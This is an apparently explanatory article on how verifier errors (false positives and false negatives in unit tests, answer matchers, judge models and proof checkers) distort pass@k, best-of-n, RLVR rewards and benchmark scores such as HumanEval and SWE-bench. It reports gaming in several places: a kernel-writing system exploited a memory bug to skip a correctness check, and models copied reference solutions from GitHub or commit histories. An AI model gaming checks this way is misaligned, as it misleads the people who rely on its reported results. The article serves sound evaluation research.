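# Reporting verifier error rates with repeated-sampling and reinforcement-learning results

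## What a verifier does in repeated sampling and reinforcement learning

A verifier is an automatic check that accepts, rejects or scores a language model's output. Language models usually generate output partly at random, so the same model with the same prompt can produce a working program on one run and a broken one on the next. It therefore helps to draw many outputs for one problem, but nobody can read thousands of them by hand. A verifier can select which output to submit, supply the reward used in training, or act as the final grader, which computes the score reported in a paper. The same program sometimes fills several of these roles in one study.

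### Kinds of verifier

An answer matcher extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a stored one. In *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an openly released family of models, a simple matcher for grade-school mathematics problems takes the last number in the response and checks it against the answer key. Matchers can make errors when equal answers are written differently. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which a comparison of character strings may treat as different.

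Unit tests run a generated program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known set, HumanEval, which has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A program that fails only on inputs outside the tests will pass. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a HumanEval task to return the positive numbers in a list. One generated solution converted decimals to whole numbers, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

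Proof checkers are stricter. Lean is a formal language for mathematics, and its checker confirms that every step of a proof follows from the previous ones. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used it to grade proofs of 130 competition-style problems. Stroebl and colleagues class such checkers as oracles that never accept a wrong proof. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

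When no program can test the output, researchers often use a judge model, a second language model that reads the output and grades it. In a customer-support evaluation, for example, a judge might check whether the reply explained the resolution clearly. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists flexibility on open-ended tasks as a strength of judge models. The weaknesses it lists include verdicts that vary from run to run and the need for calibration against human graders.

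### Two ways to be wrong

To call a verdict mistaken, we need to compare it with the verdict of a more trusted procedure, called the reference standard. Stroebl and colleagues, for example, took programs that had passed the original HumanEval tests, ran them on a much larger test suite called HumanEval+, and treated those that passed as correct. Comparing the verifier's verdicts with the reference standard's places each output in one cell of a two-by-two table. The counts below are for an imaginary batch of 1,000 outputs, of which 300 are correct.

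| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 240 (true positives) | 60 (false negatives) | 300 |
| Incorrect output | 70 (false positives) | 630 (true negatives) | 700 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect outputs that the verifier accepts, here 70 of 700, or 10%. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct outputs that it rejects, here 60 of 300, or 20%. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, here 240 of 310, or about 77%. The table has a verdict for every output, but verifiers can crash, time out or fail to parse their input. The verdict rate is the share of outputs on which a verifier returns a verdict.

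False negatives are easy to overlook in code because a failed test looks like proof of a bug. Brown and colleagues ran the tests in CodeContests, a collection of competitive-programming problems, on solutions that the collection lists as correct. For 35 of the 122 problems they could check, some of those solutions failed. One cause was that some problems allowed several correct outputs but their tests accepted only one.

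Papers define "false-positive rate" differently. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, divide by the number of incorrect outputs, as above, and so do Gupta and Joshi. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, divide by the number of accepted programs, which gives one minus precision. They picked 50 problems that their model had apparently solved in each of several datasets, read one accepted program per problem, and reported the share that was wrong: 60% for APPS, 30% for HumanEval, and 4% for CodeContests after they had added tests and dropped poorly tested problems. In the table above, the two definitions give 10% and 23% for the same verifier on the same outputs. From here on, "false-positive rate" means only the share of incorrect outputs that the verifier accepts.

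Precision depends on the model as well as on the verifier. Stroebl and colleagues built a small mathematical model of resampling, using values they had observed for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on HumanEval. The tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. On easy tasks, where the model was right 87% of the time, those rates imply that about 4% of accepted programs are wrong. On hard tasks, where it was right 13% of the time, about 63% of accepted programs are wrong, even though the FPR and FNR are the same. The same study found that weaker models had more false positives among their accepted programs. Some of that pattern would appear even if the tests caught bad code equally well from every model.

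Statisticians call 1 − FNR sensitivity and 1 − FPR specificity. Stroebl and colleagues call the same quantities completeness and soundness, respectively.

### Scoring and choosing among many outputs

The usual score for repeated sampling is pass@k, the estimated probability that at least one of k sampled outputs for a problem is acceptable to the grader. One could draw exactly k outputs per problem and count the problems with a success, but the result varies a good deal from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n (200, for k up to 100), counted the c outputs that passed, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

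1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k outputs from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to pick k that all failed. The fraction is the chance that k outputs picked at random include no success. If 2 of 10 outputs pass and k is 5, there are 252 possible sets of 5, of which 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, uses the pass rate c/n and gives 67% here. Chen and colleagues showed that this formula is biased. It is too low on average because (1 − x)^k is a convex function of x, so overestimates and underestimates of the pass rate do not cancel.

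In the pass@k formula, c counts the outputs that passed the verifier, whether or not they are correct. A false positive therefore raises pass@k as much as a correct program does, and the chance of sampling at least one false positive grows with k. The similarly named pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed. Anthropic calculates that a model that passes 75% of the time scores only 42% on pass^k at k = 3. Under this metric, a single false negative makes a run of k correct answers count as a failure.

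pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise the successful output. Chen and colleagues describe it as the result of letting an oracle that knows the unit tests pick the best of k samples. A user without those tests needs some other way to choose. In best-of-n, a verifier scores all n outputs and the system submits the one with the highest score. The scorer is often a reward model, a network trained to rate responses with a number, but cruder ones exist. One of the models that Chen and colleagues trained solved 37.7% of HumanEval with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem its pass@100 was 77.5%, yet choosing the sample to which the model itself had assigned the highest average log-probability solved only 44.5%. Li and colleagues use an intermediate metric, n@k, for a system that draws k outputs and may submit n of them, in their case ten.

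In resampling until acceptance, the verifier checks outputs one at a time against a fixed criterion, and the first one it accepts becomes the submission. The chance that this submission is correct equals the verifier's precision on that problem, regardless of the sampling budget. If the verifier has no false positives, false negatives only increase the number of samples needed. If it does have false positives, each correct output it rejects creates another opportunity for it to accept an incorrect one instead.

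Majority voting selects an answer without a verifier by submitting the most common final answer. It needs answers that can match, such as numbers, and it cannot select a correct answer that appears only rarely. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, which they call coverage, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Across majority voting and two methods that used a reward model, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Some papers use "coverage" to mean the verdict rate instead.

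### Verdicts as rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that *Tulu 3* introduced, trains a model, called the policy, on its own outputs, with a verifier's verdict as the reward. For each question, DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, sampled 16 outputs from the policy, rewarded those whose final answer matched the key or whose code passed the test cases, and compared each reward with the group's average. The update then makes outputs with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. If the verifier accepts 4 of the 16, and acceptance is the only source of reward, the average is 0.25. DeepSeek-AI divided each difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, which in this example gives every accepted output a weight of about +1.7 and every rejected one about −0.6. An incorrect output that the verifier accepts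 therefore receives the same +1.7 as a correct one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that such errors can slow learning or even reverse it.

### From accuracy to acceptance rate

In all these uses, what a researcher observes directly is how often the verifier accepts. What the researcher wants to know is accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct. A short calculation connects the two. Correct outputs make up a fraction of the total equal to the accuracy, and the verifier accepts 1 − FNR of them. Incorrect outputs make up the remaining 1 − accuracy, and it accepts FPR of those. Every accepted output belongs to one group or the other, so:

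acceptance rate = accuracy × (1 − FNR) + (1 − accuracy) × FPR

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation for judge models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classical misclassification relationship and traces the correction based on it to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

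If a model is right 30% of the time and its verifier has an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, as in the two-by-two table, the acceptance rate is 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.24 + 0.07 = 31%. This overestimates the model's accuracy by only one percentage point because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. But 7 of every 31 accepted outputs are wrong, and the verifier rejects a fifth of the correct outputs.

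They cancel exactly when accuracy equals FPR / (FPR + FNR), which for this verifier is one third. Lee and colleagues show that below that point the raw score flatters the model, and above it the score is too low. Keeping the verifier fixed and changing only the model gives:

| Accuracy | Acceptance rate | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5% | 70% |
| 30% | 31% | 23% |
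| 60% | 52% | 8% |
| 90% | 73% | 1% |

An acceptance rate close to the model's accuracy is therefore not evidence of a good verifier. If a verifier's false positive and false negative rates are both 40%, it accepts exactly half the outputs of a model that is right half the time, but 40% of those accepted outputs are wrong.

Verifier errors also distort comparisons between models. Rearranging the identity gives acceptance rate = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × accuracy. With an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, the multiplier is 0.7, so an improvement in accuracy from 30% to 50% raises the acceptance rate only from 31% to 45%. If the two error rates add up to 100%, the multiplier is zero and every model has the same acceptance rate, regardless of its accuracy.

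A reader who knows both error rates can recover the model's 30% accuracy from the acceptance rate by computing (0.31 − 0.10) / 0.70. The acceptance rate alone is not enough, because a flawless verifier would also give a score of 31% to a model that is right 31% of the time. The correction is exact only if the error rates describe the same outputs that were scored. If the rates were measured on another model's outputs or on other problems, the corrected accuracy is reliable only to the extent that the verifier errs equally often on both sets of outputs.

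## Published results that changed when the verifier was checked

Rechecking a verifier can affect a published result in several ways. The score may change, or two models may swap places in the ranking, sometimes because of a handful of problems. In other cases the score stays the same, but the recheck shows that the claim can't be judged because nobody measured the kind of error it is most vulnerable to. A lower score is little evidence that the ranking has changed, since all the models' scores may fall together, and an unmeasured error rate does not prove that a score is wrong.

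In these cases, flaws in the tests usually mattered more than the failure to report error rates. Flawed tests let a suite accept wrong programs, and leaving out the error rates keeps readers from finding out.

### HumanEval and EvalPlus

In the early 2020s, a HumanEval pass@k score was standard evidence that a model could program. The score implies that the model solved that share of the 164 problems, and the verifier is a few hand-written tests per problem. The tests were public, but counting them does not give the verifier's error rate.

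Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, added more tests to find wrong programs that the existing ones had accepted. Their system, EvalPlus, showed ChatGPT the reference solution to each problem and asked for difficult inputs. It then made random changes to these inputs without changing their types, such as adding one to a number or removing an item from a list, until it had about 1,000 more inputs per problem. It used the reference solution's output as the expected output. For 83 problems, the researchers also wrote conditions that every input had to meet, so that no program would fail on an input the problem didn't allow. The average number of tests per problem rose about 80-fold, from 9.6 to 764.

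Nearly every score fell across the 26 models they tested. The largest falls, as a share of the original score, were 19.3% at pass@1, 24.9% at pass@10 and 28.9% at pass@100. Those maxima suggest that more sampling always makes the inflation worse, but individual models differ:

| Model | pass@1, original → extended tests | Relative fall | pass@100, original → extended tests | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
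| ChatGPT | 69.4 → 62.5 | 10% | 94.0 → 91.1 | 3% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 52.0 → 43.1 | 17% | 95.0 → 89.4 | 6% |
| StableLM-7B | 2.7 → 2.6 | 4% | 15.8 → 11.9 | 25% |

A likely reason is that a strong model usually writes at least one correct program in 100 attempts, so the problem still counts as solved after the better tests reject its false positives. When a weak model loses its false positives, it often has no correct program left.

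The study is also known for a change in how models ranked. When each model wrote one program per problem, always choosing the most probable next token, ChatGPT solved 73.2% on the original tests. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, solved 73.2% and 71.3%. On the extended tests, ChatGPT dropped to 63.4%, behind WizardCoder at 64.6% and Phind at 67.1%. WizardCoder went from a tie with ChatGPT to solving two more problems, and Phind went from solving three fewer to solving six more. The change also depends on how the programs were generated. With random sampling, Phind already led ChatGPT on the original tests, and WizardCoder trailed ChatGPT on both sets. The evidence that the original tests inflated scores is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they misranked the models.

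Liu and colleagues also found that 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions were faulty. Ten had wrong logic, five failed on edge cases and three were too slow. One, a date checker, rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets. EvalPlus takes its expected outputs from the reference solutions, so faults like this would have produced tests that reject correct programs. The researchers therefore rewrote and tested all the solutions before using them.

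Models kept most of their original scores. GPT-4's, for instance, fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. The original scores were too high because the tests were not thorough enough, and this was hard to see because no one had reported the tests' error rate. The tests and reference solutions were public, so outsiders could correct the scores without help from the people who had published them.

### Sampling at large scale

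Li and colleagues estimated how often inadequate tests accepted wrong programs in their work on AlphaCode, a year before Liu and colleagues published what they describe as the first study of inadequate tests in such benchmarks. Li and colleagues' main result was that AlphaCode's best model solved 34.2% of held-out competitive-programming problems with at most ten submissions each, chosen from a very large number of samples. Weak tests are especially dangerous with that many samples. When they drew a million programs per problem on the CodeContests data as first collected, which had an average of 12.4 tests per problem, 62% of the accepted programs they read were wrong.

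Before publishing, they added tests by altering existing inputs, and kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output on it. This raised the average to 203.7 tests per problem. They also dropped poorly tested problems, and together these changes reduced the share of wrong programs to the 4% mentioned earlier.

That 4% is two programs out of 50, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 13%. The same check found that a further 42% of the accepted programs gave right answers but were too slow for the contest's limits. The 34.2% therefore needs a heavy discount if "solved" means "would have passed in the contest". An exact correction isn't possible, because the 50 programs came from a model with one billion parameters and the 34.2% came from a much larger one. AlphaCode's other main result does not depend on these tests. AlphaCode ranked on average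 within the top 54.3% of participants in ten simulated Codeforces contests, where the platform judged programs with its own hidden tests.

AlphaCode is thus an early case of good disclosure, since the table that reports the 4% also shows the overstatement that remains. Two years later, however, Brown and colleagues found that some of the altered inputs in the extra tests broke the problem's own rules, for example by supplying a zero where the statement promises a positive number. Correct programs behave differently on such inputs, which is another cause of the false negatives they found in 35 of 122 CodeContests problems. Fixed test suites for programming contests also still pass some wrong programs. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for inputs on which two candidate programs disagree, and it exposed wrong programs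 that benchmark suites had passed.

Brown and colleagues studied repeated sampling in *Large Language Monkeys*. One of their benchmarks was SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks taken from real software projects. In each task, the model receives a project's code and a report of a problem, and must write a patch, a set of edits that fixes the problem. A patch counts as correct if it passes the project's unit tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best previous single-attempt result, from any system, was 43%.

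The paper reports more about this verifier than most papers do. The tests for 34 tasks (11.3%) were flaky, meaning the same patch could pass on one run and fail on the next. For 30 of these tasks, even the known correct fix sometimes failed. The researchers ran flaky suites 11 times and took the majority verdict. They also repeated the analysis on the 266 tasks without flaky tests and found the same trend, so flakiness does not explain the rise from 15.9% to 56%.

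They did not report how often the tests accept a wrong patch, the error that most affects a score based on 250 attempts. Suppose a task is beyond the model, but one in 200 wrong patches passes the tests. Over 250 independent attempts, there is a 71% chance that at least one wrong patch passes and the task counts as solved. There was reason to worry about SWE-bench in particular. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a manual audit, SWE-Bench+, cut one agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97% by excluding patches that had passed only because the tests were weak or the task gave away the solution.

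Nobody has shown that the 56% figure is overstated, but the published error data are not enough to work out how large an overstatement could be. The paper's broad claim, that more attempts get more patches past the tests, still holds. A narrower claim is less secure. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved 29.62% of tasks at under a third of the cost of one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 26.70%. The gap is about nine tasks, and the DeepSeek model had five chances per task to benefit from a false positive, while Claude had one, so a modest error rate could reverse the order.

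### Tests that reject correct patches

SWE-bench's tests are also sometimes too strict, which became more visible as models improved. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems to screen out bad tasks, with three engineers reviewing each problem. The remaining 500 became SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presented as a more reliable measure of whether models can fix real software problems. OpenAI's disclosure described a careful human review, which is good evidence of effort, but it gave no error rate.

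By 2026 OpenAI had stopped using SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. According to the summary in Rajan (2026), *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, at least 59.4% of those tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI picked the 138 for their failures, and overly strict tests would be more common among them. On the tasks with faulty tests, the benchmark understated what models could do and rewarded models that had guessed or memorised the one form of the fix that the tests accepted.

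OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that scores on this set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that a new audit found about 30% of the tasks broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some tests required the exact class names that the original programmers had chosen.

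These figures cast doubt on a score of 80.3%. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound one. Some of those passes may be legitimate, since a broken task is not always impossible. Others must come from weak tests, leaked answers or lucky guesses, and readers can't tell the two kinds apart from the score alone.

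The most detailed account of what was wrong comes from the repair. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, used model-based audits to flag suspect tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging the flags. An edited instruction went into the new version only if a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the known fix, could solve it from the text and pass the hidden tests. In total they repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. Their categories, sorted by the direction of the error, are:

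| Defect | Effect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never state | Correct patches fail | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Correct patches fail | 10 | 5 |
| Grading setup decides the score regardless of the patch | Correct patches fail | 228 | 19 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | Mainly, incomplete patches pass | 1 | 33 |
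| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | The task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Other | Mixed | 15 | 6 |

In 403 of the 480 cases, the defect made correct patches fail. In one task, for example, every correct patch had to edit a certain test file, and the old grading program could not apply its hidden tests on top of that edit. Two models lost 44 runs to faults of this kind on the old version and none on the new one. In another task, a hidden test required an application called "Sample.app" to appear as "Sample", but the instructions did not say so. No configuration had passed that task before the repair, which added one sentence. Afterward, all five systems the researchers compared passed it.

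Scores on the repaired set are much higher. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks, and Claude Haiku 5.5, the lowest scorer, solves 87.2%. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, the range is wider, from 52.9% to 98.0%. The repair therefore changed which systems the benchmark can be used to rank. Opus 5 fails only four tasks in the full set, and Dan and colleagues say that small differences among the strongest systems on that set are not differences in capability.

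The repair also exposed inflated scores. One frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it had passed. When the researchers blocked access to GitHub, only 237 of those passes held up. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate repair by another team, reported that blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 failures into passes. If a score is reported without stating whether the model had internet access, readers cannot tell whether the model solved the tasks or downloaded the solutions.

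### Wrong patches among the passes

*TestJack* collected 8,862 runs by recent models on five coding benchmarks and tried to refute each of the 4,487 that had passed. An audit that starts from failed runs would instead mostly find tests that are too strict.

For every passing patch, a model reads the task's instructions, breaks them into separate requirements and looks for any the patch may violate. It then writes a test for each suspected fault. The test counts only if the known correct solution passes it and the patch fails it. A second model, which does not rely on the correct solution, checks that the instructions require the behaviour being tested. Without this check, a test could reject a patch for solving the problem in a different but legitimate way.

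One refuted patch had to produce a compressed snapshot smaller than a baseline. It cut the compressed data short, which made the result impossible to decompress. The patch still passed because the benchmark's test compared only the lengths.

Overall, Yao and colleagues refuted 1,545 passes, or 34.4%, which lowers the pooled score from 50.6% to 33.2%. The benchmarks differ widely:

| Benchmark | Passing runs | Share refuted | Score before → after |
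|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |

DeepSWE supplies 80% of the refutations, even though its tests were written from scratch to avoid weak ones. Without it, the refuted share falls from 34.4% to 18.6%. The 34.4% therefore describes this mix of runs rather than coding benchmarks in general. It is also the share of accepted patches that are wrong (one minus precision), so it cannot be compared with a false positive rate.

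The reliability of the 34.4% figure depends on the reference standard. Each refutation comes with a test that anyone can rerun, which is stronger evidence than a judge model's opinion. But two models decided what the instructions require, and instructions are often vague. The researchers also tried a shorter method, which audits a few runs per task and applies the resulting tests to every other run of that task. On three of the benchmarks, it rejected 1,863 passes, compared with 1,265 for the full audit, and the full audit had rejected only about half of those 1,863. The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to vague instructions.

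Other checks of the same benchmarks give very different figures. Rajan reviewed 1,344 passing patches from DeepSWE's public leaderboard and reports that a reviewing model judged only 12 of them wrong, or 0.9%, compared with TestJack's 43.5%. For SWE-bench Verified, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, wrote formal specifications of what each fix must do. They found counterexamples to about a quarter of the patches by Claude Opus 4.8 that had passed every hidden test, whereas TestJack refuted only 7.6% of a different model's passes on that benchmark. Some of these gaps must come from the different runs under review, but the size of the DeepSWE gap suggests that the studies also define "wrong" differently. TestJack counts a violation of any requirement, including one that the instructions only imply, while a formal specification covers every permitted input, even ones that no user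 is likely to try. A corrected score is therefore hard to interpret unless the report explains what standard it used.

TestJack also gives some idea of how well EvalPlus's approach works on larger tasks. The researchers ran SWE-ABS, a method that strengthens the tests in advance without looking at any model's patches, on the same three benchmarks. It found 9.9% of the faults that the full audit found. A short function can go wrong in a limited number of ways, and a thousand varied inputs will trigger most of them, but a patch to a large project can fail in ways that depend on how its author wrote it.

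TestJack's audit cut GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks from 51.4% to 36.4%, while Dan and colleagues report 95.5% for the same model on their repaired set. The runs are not directly comparable, because the higher score comes from a higher reasoning setting, a different agent program and a cleaned set of tasks. TestJack examines only passes, so it can only lower a score, whereas repairing tests that reject correct patches mostly raises one. Both corrections can be right, because a benchmark can wrongly pass some patches and wrongly reject others. Neither study measured both error rates on the same outputs, so the true accuracy on the original 731 tasks remains unknown. The repaired set may still overstate accuracy too, because Rajan, deliberately trying to fool the tests, got patches that behave differently from the correct fix past the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

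The tests caused the errors in all these benchmarks, and the errors were hard to see without the tests' error rates. The practical harm was in comparisons, where developers quoted scores a few points apart even though the tests were wrong on a much larger share of tasks.

### GPU kernels

A single false positive can distort a speed claim more than most other results. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. The company claimed that these kernels ran common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times faster than standard software. The verifier was a program that checked a kernel's output and timed it. Outside users tested the published kernels and found that some of the gains were not real. Within days, Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let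 it avoid the correctness check in some cases. The company tightened the checks and said it would revise its results.

On a pass-or-fail benchmark of 500 tasks, one false positive adds only 0.2 percentage points to the score, but there is no such limit on how much one can add to a measured speed-up. A kernel that skips the computation is faster than any that performs it, so a search for the fastest kernel will tend to select the outputs on which the verifier failed. In this case the faulty verifier inflated the reported speed-up, and inspecting the fastest few kernels before the announcement would probably have revealed the error.

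### Final answers and formal proofs

Mathematics benchmarks usually grade only the final answer, so a response with faulty reasoning passes if its answer is correct. Such a pass is a false positive if the claim is that the model can solve the problems, but not if the claim is only that it gives correct answers.

Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning in 105 Llama-3-8B-Instruct responses that had matched the stored answer on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Three of the responses were to a problem with a faulty answer key. Of the other 102, 6 had incorrect reasoning. Errors were more common on harder problems. Where the model was right at most a quarter of the time, 4 of 42 responses were faulty, against none of 30 where it was right more than three quarters of the time. These numbers are small, but we would expect this pattern if correct solutions become rarer on harder problems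 and lucky guesses do not. The share of faulty passes on an easy set like GSM8K is therefore a poor guide to the share on competition problems.

The faulty answer key is an example of both kinds of error. The problem asks for an average loss over three horse races. The key gives $3 instead of the correct $3.50 because one step uses winnings of $10 where the previous step gives $11. The smaller Llama model sometimes answered $3 and got credit for it. The larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, never gave the stored answer in 10,000 attempts, and this was the only one of the 128 sampled problems it was marked as failing. The verifier therefore ranked the smaller model above the larger one on this problem, which the correct answer does not support.

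Answer-only grading is the clearest case in which omitting the grading method can itself cause an overstatement. A paper that reports 90% may be exactly right about how many final answers were correct. But if it says the model "solved" 90% of the problems without explaining that it compared only final answers, the wording implies more than the verifier checked. Adding a sentence about the verifier would correct this without a recount.

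Formal proof rules out answers that are right only by a lucky guess, but the formal statement may not express the intended problem. *SWE-Proof* documents this for software. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to write its own formal specification of a fix and then verify its code against it, it solved no more tasks than without any specification. When it was given a correct specification, its success rate rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed the researchers' audit. The usual fault was that a specification covered only part of the required behaviour, so wrong code could satisfy it.

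In such a case the error occurs in translating the task into a specification. Ma and colleagues relied on further checks for that step, including models that tried to write incorrect programs that would still verify. They note that no formal guarantee can show that a specification matches an intention stated in ordinary language. Readers therefore can't judge whether a model whose proofs "all passed the checker" solved its tasks until they know who wrote the formal statements and how those statements were checked.

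## Naming every verifier a result depends on, and its configuration

Readers can't look up or measure a verifier's error rates without knowing which verifier the study used. Many results depend on several verifiers, which can filter the training data, assign the reward, select among samples or produce the final score. Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe the verifier in enough detail for others to reproduce its errors.

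### Listing the roles

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained small models to derive answers such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote the training problems and discarded those it judged faulty. It then answered each remaining problem eight times and compared its answers in pairs. If at least five agreed, that answer became the reference. During training, the same model judged whether the small models' answers matched the references. A different model, o3, graded answers on the final benchmark, PrincipiaBench, whose problems came from other sources.

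One model therefore filtered the data, wrote the answer key and assigned the rewards. If it wrongly treats two expressions as equal, the mistake can enter the key, and the model will then repeat it when assigning rewards. Grading by o3 against an outside key can expose such a mistake, but a test on held-out problems from the same collection, graded by GPT-OSS-120B, could not. The researchers also kept the training checkpoint with the best validation score, so the list of verifiers should include the one that graded the validation problems.

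The choice of reward verifier had a large effect when Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems with three different verifiers. The model's PrincipiaBench score was 11.31 before training. It rose to 29.66 with GPT-OSS-120B and to 14.89 with Math-Verify, a widely used answer-matching library, but fell to 8.34 with general-verifier, a small model that its developers had fine-tuned to compare answers. Readers could not tell these three runs apart if a paper named only the final grader. On an older training set with mostly numerical answers, training with the same three verifiers produced scores between 24.14 and 27.42, so the importance of this choice depends on how hard the answers are to compare.

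### One verifier in two roles

Suppose a system draws up to 100 programs per problem and submits the first one that passes a test suite. The model is right 5% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program and 5% of the incorrect ones. Almost every problem will yield a program that passes, so the system scores nearly 100% if the same tests grade the submissions. But only 51% of the submitted programs are correct, because 5% of all programs are correct and pass, while another 4.75% are incorrect and pass. Grading with the same tests cannot detect these errors, because the system has already discarded every program the tests would reject.

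*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment in which a separate grader revealed the effect of verifier errors. The researchers flipped some of a verifier's verdicts at random, used the flawed verdicts to choose among 32 answers to each GSM8K problem, and graded the chosen answers with the intact verifier. Without flips, the chosen answer was right 77.2% of the time, the same as pass@32. Accuracy fell to 53.1% with 10% of verdicts flipped, and to 21.1% with half flipped, which was no better than making no selection. If the flips are independent, a verifier with 10% of its verdicts flipped has a 97% chance of accepting at least one of 32 wrong answers, so grading with the flawed verdicts would have given the system with 53.1% accuracy a score of at least 97%.

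The same problem arises when one verifier both supplies the training reward and measures progress. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small code model on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python problems. In half of the runs the reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and in the other half from about 105 newer tests per task. The runs with the original tests received 8.37 percentage points more training reward, but scored 0.20 points lower on held-out tasks graded with the newer tests, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. Someone who looked only at training reward would have preferred the original, weaker tests. Because the newer tests graded both groups, a fault in them could favour the runs trained with them.

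In image generation, *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) also selects with one model and reports results with a different metric, to avoid overfitting to the metric.

Using a separate grader does not prevent an inflated score if the same problems are used to choose a system and to report its score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares two systems with identical true performance, one of which was chosen from more candidate versions. Reporting the best candidate's score on the data used to pick it inflated the result by 1.5 points with 3 candidates and by 4.0 points with 50. The inflation comes from luck, which even a perfect verifier cannot remove, so the winner should be scored on fresh problems. A paper should therefore name each verifier and state which problems it scored.

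### Where errors enter

Gupta and Joshi identify four points where errors enter a training run. Errors enter sampling and grading at the same points, and each point needs a different disclosure.

Reference answers can be wrong or incomplete, and even a flawless comparison with a wrong reference answer gives a wrong verdict, as in the horse-racing problem from GSM8K. Gupta and Joshi cite an error rate of about 20% for the labels in PRM800K, a collection of step-by-step marks on mathematics solutions. In another study they cite, researchers collected a model's apparently wrong answers to use as deliberately false labels, but 16.4% of those answers were correct. A paper should state whether its reference answers came from people, a model or an existing dataset, and which version it used.

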